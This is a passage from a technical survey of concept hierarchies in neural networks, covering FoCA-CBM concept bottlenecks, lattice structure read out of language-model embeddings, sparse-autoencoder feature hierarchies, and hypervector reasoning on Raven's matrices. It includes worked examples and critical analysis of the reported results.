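The main results use only two levels. The lower one has exactly one concept per class, so its groups are single classes and its attribute set is the full list, which makes it an ordinary concept bottleneck. The lattice therefore adds only one level beyond this bottleneck, attached to the third block. For AwA2, whose lattice has 26 levels, the added level is level 3.

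### A cat at two levels

Take a context with four classes:

| | animal | domesticated | feline | striped | barks | hooves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | × | × | | | × | |
| cat | × | × | × | | | |
| tiger | × | | × | × | | |
| zebra | × | | | × | | × |

Level 1 has one concept for each class. Level 2 has three concepts, with the extents {dog, cat}, {cat, tiger} and {tiger, zebra}, which Vemuri and colleagues also use as an example. The cat is in the first two, so its class group at level 2 is {dog, cat, tiger}.

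For a picture of a cat, the third block should therefore answer yes to animal, domesticated and feline, and no to striped. Its classifier should accept dog, cat and tiger and reject zebra. The last block has all six attributes and should pick out the cat alone. Suppose the scores are as follows:

| | dog | cat | tiger | zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third block, score | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | −3.0 |
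| Third block, after sigmoid | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| Last block, score | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Last block, refined score | 1.76 | 2.86 | 1.10 | 0.19 |

The last block alone would have classified the image as a zebra, perhaps because the cat is striped. But the third block had almost ruled zebra out, so the refined score for zebra is close to zero and cat has the highest score.

The formula pulls a rejected class's score towards zero, which is a penalty only if the score was positive, so it doesn't strictly eliminate the class. If the last block had given zebra −4.0, the refined score would have been −0.19, so the early rejection would have raised zebra's score. Training can presumably avoid this, but the formula doesn't prevent it.

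### Accuracy and clusters

Vemuri and colleagues compared FoCA-CBM with ten other bottleneck models and with a simpler variant of their own, which stacks the attribute layers after the last block instead of spreading them through the network. The table gives test accuracy in per cent:

| | ImageNet100 | AwA2 | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 88.27 | 90.36 | 76.63 |
| Best of the ten other models | 88.27 | 93.11 | 79.13 |
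| Simpler variant | 88.36 | 88.26 | 82.41 |
| FoCA-CBM | 91.88 | 92.13 | 79.47 |

FoCA-CBM has clearly the highest score on ImageNet100. On AwA2 it scores lower than two models, the better of which represents each attribute by a vector instead of a single number. On CIFAR100 it scores slightly higher than the best of the ten outside models but almost three points lower than its own simpler variant, so spreading the attributes through the network doesn't always help. With a vision transformer, a more recent type of image network, it scores 86.65 on CIFAR100, compared with 84.49 for an ordinary bottleneck.

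Much of the gain on ImageNet100 seems to come from the refinement step. Without it, accuracy fell from 91.92 to 88.19, about the same as an ordinary bottleneck. The choice of level also affects accuracy. The density rule picks level 5 for the third block on ImageNet100, and using level 3 instead gave only 88.30. On CIFAR100, level 5 gave 73.91, which is worse than having no extra level.

The hierarchy may not have to be a concept lattice. Vemuri and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to write a two-level hierarchy of general and specific attributes, with matching class groups. The resulting models scored 91.47 on ImageNet100, 92.67 on AwA2 and 80.35 on CIFAR100, slightly better than the lattice on two of the three datasets. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) prescribes no hierarchy and lets one emerge in training.

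FoCA-CBM does better on two measures of how well the network's internal representations separate the classes. The first, cluster impurity, is roughly the chance that two images from the same cluster belong to different classes. Averaged over the blocks, it was 0.573 on ImageNet100, 0.571 on AwA2 and 0.622 on CIFAR100, compared with 0.659, 0.615 and 0.705 for the best outside models. FoCA-CBM also did better on all three datasets on the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the spread of clusters with the distances between them. But FoCA-CBM is trained directly on class groups at the third block and an ordinary bottleneck isn't, so the better separation in the middle of the network is partly a direct result of the training loss.

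Computing the lattice added little time: about 2 seconds for CIFAR100, 4.5 for ImageNet100 and 37 for AwA2, compared with 40 minutes to 3 hours for training on a single graphics card. AwA2 has the smallest table but by far the largest lattice, with 64,315 concepts against 1,593 for ImageNet100, because crosses fill 37% of its cells instead of under 3%.

### Leakage or fragility

An attribute score can contain more than the attribute. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines this leakage formally as

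I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y),

where Ĉᵢ is the model's score for an attribute, Cᵢ is the true label and Y is the class. I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score handwritten digits on two attributes, "is a four" and "is a five", and then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. The images contained no fours or fives, so the true attributes were useless and accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The score for "is a four" depends on how much a digit looks like a four, so it gives some information about which digit it is.

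Some features of FoCA-CBM could encourage leakage. Its classifiers take raw scores, not yes/no answers, and *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) found that graded scores leak more. It also depends heavily on joint training. On ImageNet100, accuracy was 91.88% with joint training, 86.69% with sequential training and 77.54% with independent training. Vemuri and colleagues say accuracy falls without joint training because errors build up from level to level and because the refinement step needs the parts to train together. Leakage would produce the same pattern, because a classifier trained on true attributes can't learn to use extra information in the scores.

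The attributes may also correspond only loosely to their names. Raising α from 0.01 to 1 increased attribute accuracy on ImageNet100 from 88.5% to 95.2% but lowered class accuracy by several points. A class has only about 18 of the 700 attributes, so if the measure counts every yes/no prediction equally, a model that always predicted "no" would score about 97%.

Vemuri and colleagues tested for leakage by switching off a random 1% of the attributes in the trained models:

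| Hierarchy | ImageNet100 | AwA2 | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept lattice | 91.88 → 60.57 | 92.13 → 91.51 | 79.47 → 51.06 |
| GPT-4 | 91.47 → 89.20 | 92.67 → 92.30 | 80.35 → 76.16 |

They interpret the large drops as evidence that the lattice model relies on its stated attributes, and the small drops as evidence that the GPT-4 model relies on other information.

The drop on ImageNet100 is suspiciously large. Switching off one per cent of the 700 attributes removes seven. The chance that seven random picks include any of a class's 18 attributes is about one in six, or three in ten if each of the two attribute layers has its own draw. Even if the model then misclassified every affected image, accuracy would stay at about 64%. So unless the draw included something as common as "animal", the model must also have failed on images that had lost no attributes. This could happen if switching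 off an attribute means setting its raw score to zero, because an absent attribute normally has a negative score and zero would mean "maybe".

The result suggests that the model relies on its attribute scores. It also suggests that the model is fragile, since someone who knew 17 of a stork's 18 attributes could probably still name the bird.

The AwA2 result is a problem for the leakage interpretation. Switching off 1% of the attributes there removes about one of the 85, and a class has 31 on average, so over a third of the images lose an attribute they should have. Accuracy barely changed, which by the same reasoning would mean that the lattice model is leaky on AwA2. The attributes may instead overlap enough for the model to classify accurately without one of them, but that could equally explain the GPT-4 model's small drop on ImageNet100.

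*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used a similar test earlier, removing the most important attributes first and comparing the results with a model built on random "attributes". Alshami and colleagues instead use deletion to check whether a prediction depends on a compact set of attributes. They measure leakage separately, with a score from *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini and Chakraborti, 2025) based on the gap in mutual information between predicted and true attributes. The accuracy of a model with severe leakage could still collapse when attributes are deleted, if their scores carried the hidden information.

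Two other tests would be more direct, but Vemuri and colleagues report neither. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares how well a simple classifier does with predicted attributes and with true ones. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains each model with the attribute labels shuffled between images, so the labels carry no information about the class.

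Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a model needs some leakage when the attribute list is incomplete. With only 22 attributes for the birds, a leaky model reached 73.3% accuracy and a non-leaky one 47.6%. Some other leaky models stopped responding to corrected attributes, but this one still responded well because its training had included such corrections. On this view, interventions are a better test than deletion of whether the attributes matter.

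### Correcting attributes at the right level

A model that mistakes a dog for an elephant probably got a general attribute wrong, while confusing a dog with a cat is more likely to come from an error in a specific one. Vemuri and colleagues therefore find the level at which the true class dropped out of the predicted group, change random attributes there and pass the effect forward. They tested this on four random sets of misclassified ImageNet100 images, with 20 interventions per image and ten trials. In every set, this method corrected more errors than changing attributes only in the last layer.

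They also replaced predicted attributes with true ones across the whole test set, and the general layer gave the largest gain per correction. This is encouraging, but a large effect is expected because a general attribute such as "reptile" affects many classes at once. The experiment on misclassified images compares only the layers of FoCA-CBM, so it doesn't show that FoCA-CBM is easier to correct than other bottleneck models.

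### What the two theorems assume

The first theorem states that order violations are much less likely with lattice groups than with random groups. A violation occurs when the model accepts a class at one level after rejecting it at a more general level. The theorem assumes that the optimal training loss is zero, that the network's loss is within ε of that optimum, and that the probabilities of violations at neighbouring levels add up to at most 1/e. With a threshold of 0.5, the proof shows that the probability of no violation is at least about e^(−3.9ε), which approaches 1 as ε approaches zero.

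The proof also requires every class group to lie inside the group one level up. This can fail when levels are counted from the bottom, as they are in the experiments. In the lattice of sparrow, penguin, bat and dog, the concept {bat, dog} is at level 2, and the only concept at level 3 is {sparrow, penguin, bat}. The dog therefore belongs to {bat, dog} at level 2 but to no group at level 3. A network trained on level 3 would learn to reject every class for a picture of a dog. Counting down from the top would repair this step of the proof.

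Vemuri and colleagues support the theorem with an experiment in which each training image had a wrong class group half the time. Accuracy fell from 91.36 to 28.96. This shows that wrong groups reduce accuracy, but not that lattice groups are better than other sensible ones.

The second theorem gives a lower bound on how much more information a block contains about the class than the previous supervised block does. The bound is the gain implied by the lattice levels, minus an error that shrinks as the training loss falls and the number of images N grows. The theorem assumes that the loss on the class groups is small and that the gap between block density and level density shrinks like 1/√N. The second assumption is hard to justify because a lattice has fixed levels, and adding images won't create one that fits better.

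### No test under distribution shift

Both theorems and all the experiments, including those in the appendices, concern data from the same source as the training set. Researchers often use AwA2 to test recognition of animals that were missing from training, but Vemuri and colleagues train and test on all 50 animals. Their classifiers have one output per training class, so a new animal would need a new output even if all its attributes had appeared in training.

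The nearest evidence comes from Koh and colleagues, who cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. They gave each species one kind of background in training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network's error rate was 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for a jointly trained bottleneck. They explain that several species share each attribute, so the attribute appears against several backgrounds in training and the network is less likely to associate it with any one of them.

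General attributes belong to even more classes, so FoCA-CBM might resist such shifts better still. But Koh and colleagues warn that the benefit depends on the choice of attributes, and theirs all described the bird itself. In ImageNet100, the attributes of a Komodo dragon include a zoo, a cage and a heat lamp. A network that learned these attributes could have more trouble recognising the animal in the wild.

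## Reading a concept lattice out of a language model

Binder and FoCA-CBM both impose an order on a model during training. Ordinary language models are trained without such an order, but they learn from text that sparrows are birds and that birds have wings. Xiong (2026) argues in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* that their internal vectors reflect this hierarchy.

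### Attributes as half-spaces

The argument starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a language model represents a feature of meaning as a direction in its embedding space. The idea goes back to word embeddings, where the vector from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the vector from "king" to "queen". Xiong uses a stricter definition from Park, Choe and Veitch (2024). A language model turns the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x). It also has a vector γ(y) for each possible next word y, and it gives y a probability proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). A direction represents an attribute if adding it to λ(x) makes the attribute more likely in the next word without changing the probability of unrelated attributes. For example, a direction for "French instead of English" should make the next word more likely to be French without changing how likely it is to be plural.

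This covers one attribute at a time and does not specify how sparrow relates to bird. Xiong adds a threshold to each direction. An object g with embedding v_g has attribute m if v_g·ℓ_m ≥ τ_m, where ℓ_m is the direction and τ_m the threshold. Each attribute then corresponds to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. A concept with several attributes corresponds to the region where their half-spaces overlap.

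Two dimensions are enough for the four animals from the first section. Place the sparrow at (1, 2), the penguin at (1, 0), the bat at (−1, 2) and the dog at (−1, 0):

| Attribute | Direction | Threshold | sparrow | penguin | bat | dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wings | (1, 1) | 0 | 3 × | 1 × | 1 × | −1 |
| flies | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 × | 0 | 2 × | 0 |
| eggs | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 × | 1 × | −1 | −1 |
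| mammal | (−1, 0) | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 × | 1 × |

The crosses match the original table, so they give the same eight concepts. The region for winged mammals contains only the bat.

Real attributes rarely separate this cleanly, so Xiong replaces the yes/no rule with a probability, called soft incidence:

P(g has m) = σ(α(v_g·ℓ_m − τ_m)).

Here σ is the sigmoid function, and a larger α makes the boundary sharper. A cell gets a cross if its probability is at least a chosen level δ. With α = 1 and δ = 0.5, all the crosses above remain. With δ = 0.9, only the cross for the sparrow's wings remains, and the lattice shrinks from eight concepts to three.

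Xiong proves that the concepts form a complete lattice for any value of δ. This is Wille's general result about yes/no tables, and Xiong notes in the proof that the statement is "a standard FCA result" once the table is fixed. The theorem would also hold for random embeddings with random directions and thresholds, so it isn't evidence about language models in particular.

If the directions are linearly independent, a single shift of all the embeddings can also set every threshold to zero. Independence is plausible for 100 directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. However, it also means that every combination of attributes has its own region, including combinations that no animal has. The half-spaces alone therefore can't establish a rule such as "winged mammals fly", which can only come from where the model places the animals. Experiments are needed to test whether that placement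 matches any real hierarchy.

### Estimating the directions

Xiong tests three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, on five parts of WordNet:

| | Animals | Plants | Food | Events | Cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 7,342 | 7,704 | 2,506 | 1,009 | 2,802 |
| Attributes | 100 | 145 | 184 | 60 | 107 |

WordNet doesn't list attributes, so the attributes and the labels for which objects have them came from GPT-4o. To get an object's embedding, Xiong takes the last-layer vectors of the language model under study, averages them over the tokens of each of the object's names, and then averages the results across names. The German shepherd's embedding, for example, is an average over four names, including "alsatian".

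The direction for an attribute comes from linear discriminant analysis:

ℓ_m = (Σ₊ + Σ₋ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

The vectors μ₊ and μ₋ are the average embeddings of the objects with and without the attribute, and the matrices Σ₊ and Σ₋ describe how the two groups spread around their averages. The small term λI keeps the inverse stable. The difference μ₊ − μ₋ would already be a usable direction, and multiplying it by the inverse gives less weight to directions in which the objects vary a lot within each group. The threshold is halfway between the two groups' average projections.

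The table gives F1 scores for predicting attributes. They seem to be averages over "yes" and "no" answers, and a random baseline scores between 45 and 50. The centroid baseline uses only averages of embeddings, and the last row gives its best result across the three models.

| | Animals | Plants | Food | Events | Cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.5 | 82.4 | 80.1 | 71.5 | 75.0 |
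| Gemma 7B | 83.2 | 83.2 | 80.0 | 71.4 | 75.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.8 | 81.7 | 78.2 | 69.7 | 74.1 |
| Centroid baseline | 63.7 | 63.3 | 68.1 | 63.9 | 68.4 |

The embeddings contain a lot of linear information about these attributes. Xiong mentions a training set but doesn't say how the objects were split, which matters because Llama's embeddings have 4,096 components. With fewer objects than components, a linear rule can usually fit even random labels. The scores don't look like memorisation, though, since events have the fewest objects but the lowest scores. Repeating the experiment with shuffled labels would show whether memorisation explains the scores.

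The labels are a more serious limitation. GPT-4o was trained on much the same kind of text as the three models, so a high score partly measures agreement between language models. If GPT-4o wrongly labels a beetle as able to fly, a smaller model that makes the same mistake gets credit for it.

Xiong suggests that physical things score higher because people can perceive their attributes, while abstract ones depend more on the situation. The amount of data could also contribute, but it can't fully explain the difference, because food has fewer objects than cognition and still scores higher. GPT-4o's labels may also be less reliable for abstract terms. In a comparison of Llama 3 models from 3 to 70 billion parameters, larger models did slightly better on the physical domains and much better on the abstract ones.

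### Inferring what is a kind of what

The next experiment asks whether one concept falls under another. Xiong gives each concept A a profile π_A, which lists its projections onto all the attribute directions and is scaled to length 1. The inclusion score is

Inclusion(A ⊑ B) = Σ_m φ(π_B(m)) σ(π_A(m)) / Σ_m φ(π_B(m)), where φ(x) = log(1 + eˣ).

The function φ gives more weight to the attributes that are strong in B, and σ measures how strongly A has each of them. A sparrow should score high against bird because it has most of the attributes that characterise birds.

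The score is much looser than inclusion in a concept lattice. Suppose an attribute counts +0.5 if an animal has it and −0.5 if it doesn't, and take the concept {sparrow, penguin}, with the intent {wings, eggs}. The sparrow's inclusion score is 0.58, the penguin's 0.54, the bat's 0.54 and the dog's 0.42. The bat lays no eggs, but it scores about the same as the penguin because it has two attributes that the penguin lacks. In a concept lattice, or in Binder, the missing attribute would rule the bat out. With 100 attributes, the entries of a profile are typically around 0.1, which pushes all the scores closer to 0.5.

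The scores still predict WordNet's is-a relation better than chance:

| F1 | Animals | Plants | Food | Events | Cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.1 | 70.4 | 75.4 | 68.3 | 69.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 75.1 | 71.4 | 75.6 | 65.6 | 66.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.1 | 57.1 | 62.0 | 61.8 | 61.1 |
| Centroid baseline | 66.7 | 63.8 | 55.7 | 59.1 | 56.8 |

The method beats the centroid baseline for the same model in 14 of 15 cases. The exception is Mistral on plants, where the baseline scores 60.5. These results are better evidence than the attribute scores because people, not GPT-4o, wrote WordNet's hierarchy.

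It is weak evidence for a lattice, however. On food, the random baseline has a precision of 25, a recall of 50 and an F1 of 33.3, exactly the scores produced by giving every pair the same answer when half the pairs are true. On this balanced test, Llama is wrong about a quarter of the time. If it were wrong equally often on all 6.3 million ordered pairs of foods, it would produce about 1.5 million false links, while WordNet has 2,628 direct links.

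Xiong also doesn't compute the lattice of the thresholded table and compare it with the lattice of GPT-4o's table. The two would probably differ a lot. Even if 90% of the cells were right and the errors were independent, the chance of getting all 100 of an animal's attributes right would be only about 3 in 100,000. WordNet is not an ideal target either, because it isn't the lattice of GPT-4o's table. If that table marks birds as flying and penguins as not flying, strict inclusion puts the penguin outside bird, however WordNet classifies it.

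The experiments also don't test the causal part of the definition, which concerns how adding a direction to the model's internal vector changes the output. A direction can separate flying animals from the rest even if the model never uses it. DISCOVER, a method for approximating a network with tensor products, includes a causal test. Xiong proposes steering a model towards the meet or join of two concepts, but only as future work. Some concepts may not fit the scheme at all. For example, Xiong notes that the months of the year, which form a cycle, may have no single linear direction.

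### Which way round are meet and join?

For two concepts A and B, Xiong defines soft versions of meet and join by

π_{A∧B}(m) = min(π_A(m), π_B(m)) and π_{A∨B}(m) = max(π_A(m), π_B(m)).

The sparrow and the bat are an example of the problem. Taking the minimum keeps their shared attributes, {wings, flies}, which are the intent of their join, the concept {sparrow, bat}. Taking the maximum gives all four attributes, which are the intent of their meet, the empty bottom concept. Binder also uses OR for the meet and AND for the join.

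The formula also conflicts with Xiong's definition, in which the meet is the region that satisfies the attributes of both concepts. Both the conference paper and the preprint Xiong posted in March 2026 include the formula. A likely source of the confusion is fuzzy logic, where the minimum is a standard choice for "and". For example, the degree to which something is both a pet and a predator can be the smaller of its degrees of membership in the two concepts. That rule applies to an object's membership, whereas Xiong's profiles describe which attributes a concept requires. A concept that requires more attributes covers fewer objects, so the order reverses.

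The published examples have general terms under join and specific ones under meet, as they should, so the slip may be confined to the printed formula. For dog and wolf, the join gives "predator", "animal" and "canine", and the meet gives "dog", "hound" and "puppy". But a meet should contain things that fall under both words, and a hound is not a wolf. The meets for horse and zebra ("pony" and "stallion") and for carrot and parsnip ("radish" and "beet") also contain neighbours of the two words instead. For sparrow and robin, "songbird" appears in both the join and the meet.

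Xiong also samples 200 pairs per domain that have a common ancestor and a common descendant in WordNet, and checks how highly the method ranks the correct meet and join. The method beats both baselines in every domain. However, the animal data have only about 130 more is-a links than a tree would, so two animal categories rarely share a descendant unless one contains the other. Unless Xiong excluded such pairs, most of the animal pairs are probably like dog and canine, whose meet is dog and whose join is canine. Xiong also takes the "lowest" shared descendant as the correct meet, but a meet is the highest one.

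### Building the table from predictions

An earlier method does not require training attribute directions. *From Tokens to Lattices* (Xiong and Staab, 2025) studies masked language models such as BERT, which learn by predicting hidden words. It uses patterns with two gaps, such as "The ___ is an animal that can ___". When the second gap is filled with "fly", the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary for the first gap, including every animal on the list whose name is a single token. One prompt per attribute therefore fills a whole column of the table.

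They used three patterns for each topic and took either the average or the maximum of the probabilities. Since most of these are tiny, they took logarithms, rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1 across the table, and put a cross wherever the value exceeded a threshold α:

(log p − min log p) / (max log p − min log p) > α.

A threshold of about 0.6 worked best. The resulting lattice for countries and official languages contains a concept for places where people speak both German and French, and its extent includes Switzerland, Luxembourg and Belgium. English has no everyday word for that group, so a method that looked only for named categories would have missed it.

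Xiong and Staab tested how highly the models rank true pairs, using the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. On official languages, BERT-base scored 0.842, while a baseline that compared embeddings by distance scored 0.340. On 25 animal behaviours, the best score was 0.208. Xiong and Staab attribute the lower score on behaviours to BERT's training data, which included Wikipedia, where official languages are probably mentioned more often than animal behaviours. The scoring may also explain part of the difference. Unless it ignores the other correct answers when ranking each one, an animal with ten true behaviours would average only 0.29 even if the model ranked those ten above all the others.

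A further test was to predict whether an object has all the attributes of a given concept. The best F1 scores were 0.709 for languages, 0.651 for animals and 0.611 for diseases and their symptoms. On diseases, only BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical text, was useful, and the ordinary BERT models scored 0.1 or less. The lattice method didn't always beat the distance baseline. With BioBERT on animals, it scored 0.631 and the baseline scored 0.632.

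Xiong and Staab also try to explain where the table comes from. If every sentence in the training data states a true pair of object and attribute, then counting pairs recovers the true table as the data grow. This shows that such text contains the information, but not that BERT extracts it by anything like counting. Their second result is that a pattern that brings in other information can distort the measured link between object and attribute. The amount of distortion depends on how much uncertainty the pattern leaves about that information.

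### Tables without labels: sparse autoencoders

Both methods need someone to choose the attributes, but a sparse autoencoder can learn them. This small network learns to rebuild another model's internal vectors from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Recording which features are active on each input gives a formal context with inputs as objects and features as attributes. In the simplest design, a feature is active when w·x + b > 0, so the vectors that activate it form a half-space, as in Xiong's hypothesis.

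Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, examined such contexts for 36 sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B. Their main test used spelling, where the correct hierarchy is certain because every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s". They matched each human concept to the feature with the smallest set of tokens that covered at least 70% of the concept, then checked whether nested concepts had nested features.

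Only 0.8% of the 58,104 nested pairs kept their order. In 39% both concepts had the same feature, in 29% neither feature lay inside the other, and in most of the rest at least one concept had no matching feature. To test whether small concepts fail to nest by accident, Zhang and colleagues replaced each two-letter prefix with a random subset, of the same size, of the tokens starting with the same letter. The share of pairs that did not nest fell from 27% to 1.4%, so the failures depend on which tokens a prefix contains.

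The features seem to represent something slightly different from the human concepts. The feature for "b" is also active on "getBean" and "listBox", which suggests that it roughly means "b near the start". The prefix "tw" therefore fits under both "t" and "w", and in one autoencoder it ended up under "w" because that feature is smaller. The problem also affects concepts other than spelling, such as lists of weekdays and months. These lists often have their own features, but in 60% of cases these were not nested inside the feature for their broader group, such as "time", compared with 13% for random subsets.

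Going from features to human concepts worked better. For each feature, Zhang and colleagues looked for the smallest other feature that covered at least 70% of its tokens. When this broader feature was active on under 1% of all tokens, 70% of 40 tested pairs were real cases of "is a kind of", such as features for Reuters and CNN under one for news media. When it was active on more than 10% of tokens, only 3% of pairs were. Of the features that lie under another one, 87% lie under one of these very broad features, so most of the order in the lattice does not represent "is a kind of".

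Some meets were informative. For example, a feature for ancient names and another for outdated things overlapped on words such as "ancient", "fossil" and "antiquity". A short description fitted the overlap well for 31% of the 120 pairs of features that were often active together. But six of the overlaps had no recognisable meaning, even when the two features were active together 18 times as often as chance.

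A hierarchy of features can also appear where the data have none. In an experiment with artificial clusters of points, the lattice contained parent–child relations that were not in the labels, because of how the points were arranged. The regions for inner clusters covered 92–95% of their outer neighbours, while the regions for outer clusters covered 70–73% of their inner neighbours. Xiong's theorem raises the same difficulty, since a lattice always appears and only a comparison with something outside the table can give it a meaning.

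### When the general feature goes quiet

An implication such as "sparrow implies bird" requires the bird feature to be active whenever the sparrow feature is. Training a sparse autoencoder works against this because it rewards using few features, and the bird feature is redundant when the sparrow feature already carries the information that something is a bird. The bird feature may therefore fail to activate on sparrows, a problem researchers call feature absorption.

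Zhang and colleagues found that the number of features that can be active at once makes a large difference. In one large type of autoencoder, with 40 active features allowed, the general feature was active 41% of the time that the specific one was. Allowing 160 raised this to 91%. Allowing 640 raised it to 99%, but the general feature became so broad that it covered at least half the tokens of about nine different letters. An analyst could therefore find a broken, good or nearly meaningless hierarchy in the same model, depending on how many features could be active.

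Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, report similar problems with images. They compared six types of sparse autoencoder, trained on internal vectors from the image models CLIP and DINOv2 and from the image part of Gemma 4. For five of the types, they linked a general feature to a specific one if the general feature was usually active when the specific one was. This rule itself makes obvious cases of absorption rare among the links, so they also looked at how strongly the features were active.

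They found a softer form of absorption, in which both features are active but the general one tends to respond more weakly when the specific one responds more strongly. A threshold would hide this as long as both responses stay above it, but a graded score such as Xiong's would not.

Most of the hierarchies were also shallow. On CLIP, only 80 of the 2,120 features in a standard autoencoder's hierarchy were at the third level or deeper. The exception was a type of autoencoder trained to rebuild its input at several levels of sparsity at once, which had 1,147 of its 3,341 features at those levels. Its hierarchy put chickens under birds, and roosters, hens and eggs under chickens. It also put angels under birds, and both billiard tables and swimming pools under "pool", probably because CLIP learned from captions as well as pictures.

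H-SAE, one of the six types, has a two-level hierarchy built into its architecture. Its general and specific features were reliably active together, as the design requires, but the specific features were often more abstract than the general ones above them or had no clear meaning.

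## Hypervectors between a vision network and a rule reasoner: Raven's matrices

A hypervector can describe a particular picture, which a concept lattice cannot. A group at IBM Research and ETH Zurich used this in their neuro-vector-symbolic architecture (NVSA). An image network turns each picture into a hypervector, and a reasoner with hand-written rules does algebra on it. In *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues (2022) tested NVSA on picture puzzles that psychologists have long used to measure abstract reasoning.

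### The puzzle and its shortcut

Each puzzle has nine panels in a 3×3 grid. The last panel is blank, and the solver picks the missing one from eight candidates. RAVEN, a computer-generated dataset, contains 70,000 such puzzles in seven layouts, from a single shape in each panel to a grid of up to nine. The shapes come in five types, six sizes and ten shades, and their number and position can also vary. Each attribute follows one of four rules along the rows:

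- **Constant:** the value stays the same.
- **Progression:** the value rises or falls by 1 or 2 at each step.
- **Arithmetic:** the third value is the sum or the difference of the first two.
- **Distribute three:** the same three values appear in every row, in a different order.

Here is a small puzzle that uses three of these rules:

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | circle, size 4, shade 2 | square, size 4, shade 3 | triangle, size 4, shade 5 |
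| Row 2 | square, size 2, shade 1 | triangle, size 2, shade 6 | circle, size 2, shade 7 |
| Row 3 | triangle, size 5, shade 4 | circle, size 5, shade 2 | ? |

The type follows the distribute-three rule, the size is constant and the shades add up, so the answer is a square of size 5 and shade 6.

In the original RAVEN, each wrong candidate differed from the right one in a single attribute, so a network could find the right answer without using the grid by picking the candidate with the most common value of every attribute. I-RAVEN, a corrected version from 2021, keeps the grids but balances the candidates. In a one-shape puzzle, the candidates are all eight combinations of the right value and one wrong value for each of three attributes. The neural network CoPINet scored 91.4% on RAVEN but 46.1% on I-RAVEN.

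### From pixels to probabilities

NVSA has a codebook of random bipolar hypervectors for each attribute: five types, six sizes, ten shades and 22 positions. An object's vector is the product of its four attribute vectors, and a panel's vector is the sum of its objects' vectors. There are 5 × 6 × 10 × 22 = 6,600 possible objects, but the vectors have only 512 components.

The image network is a ResNet-18 with 512 outputs. Training pushes these outputs towards the sum of the vectors for the objects in the picture. NVSA then compares the output with all 6,600 object vectors. Two unrelated 512-dimensional vectors typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, while an exact sum of nine object vectors has a cosine of about 0.33 with each of them. Because NVSA has the full list of objects, it also doesn't have to split a product into its factors, which is a hard search problem.

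To get the probability of shade 2 at some position, NVSA adds up the positive cosines of all objects with that shade at that position. It does the same for the other nine shades and converts the ten totals into probabilities. The reasoner receives a distribution such as "80% shade 2, 20% shade 3" instead of a single shade.

### Adding numbers by binding

The reasoner uses a different kind of hypervector, with 1,024 components in four blocks of 256. Each block contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so four positions describe the whole vector. Binding is Plate's circular convolution within each block, which here amounts to adding the positions of the 1s modulo 256. Unbinding subtracts them, also modulo 256. The similarity of two vectors is the share of blocks in which their 1s are in the same position.

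To encode numbers, NVSA draws one random vector e and represents the number v by e bound with itself v times, written eᵛ. Binding then adds the numbers, because

eᵛ ⊗ eʷ = eᵛ⁺ʷ.

This method is called fractional power encoding, since a version of it also works for numbers between the integers. Suppose the 1s of e are at positions 37, 90, 201 and 14. The third row of the puzzle then has these vectors for its shades:

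| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | 37 | 90 | 201 | 14 |
| e⁴ (panel 1) | 148 | 104 | 36 | 56 |
| e² (panel 2) | 74 | 180 | 146 | 28 |
| e⁴ ⊗ e² | 222 | 28 | 182 | 84 |
| e⁶ | 222 | 28 | 182 | 84 |

In block 2, for example, 104 + 180 = 284, which becomes 28 after subtracting 256. Multiplying 90 by 6 gives 540, which also becomes 28 after subtracting 256 twice.

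The sums are exact, but the code has little of a learned embedding's graded similarity. In this example, the vectors for 5 and 6 share no 1s, so 5 is no closer to 6 than to 9.

The method also handles uncertainty. A distribution becomes a weighted sum of number vectors, and binding works on every term at once. If the first shade in row 1 is 2 with probability 0.8 and 3 with probability 0.2, then

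(0.8e² + 0.2e³) ⊗ e³ = 0.8e⁵ + 0.2e⁶.

This is the correct distribution for the sum. Its similarity to e⁵, the third panel in the row, is 0.8.

### Choosing and applying a rule

For each attribute, NVSA scores every rule on the first two rows. Writing aᵢⱼ for the vector of the panel in row i and column j, the score for addition is

u = sim(a₁₁ ⊗ a₁₂, a₁₃) · sim(a₂₁ ⊗ a₂₂, a₂₃) · h,

where h is an extra check that depends on the rule. With the uncertain shade above, the first factor is 0.8 and the second is 1, since 1 + 6 = 7. If addition gets the highest score, NVSA computes a₃₁ ⊗ a₃₂ and compares the result with the codebook to get a distribution for the missing panel. It does this for every attribute and picks the candidate whose distributions are closest to the predicted ones.

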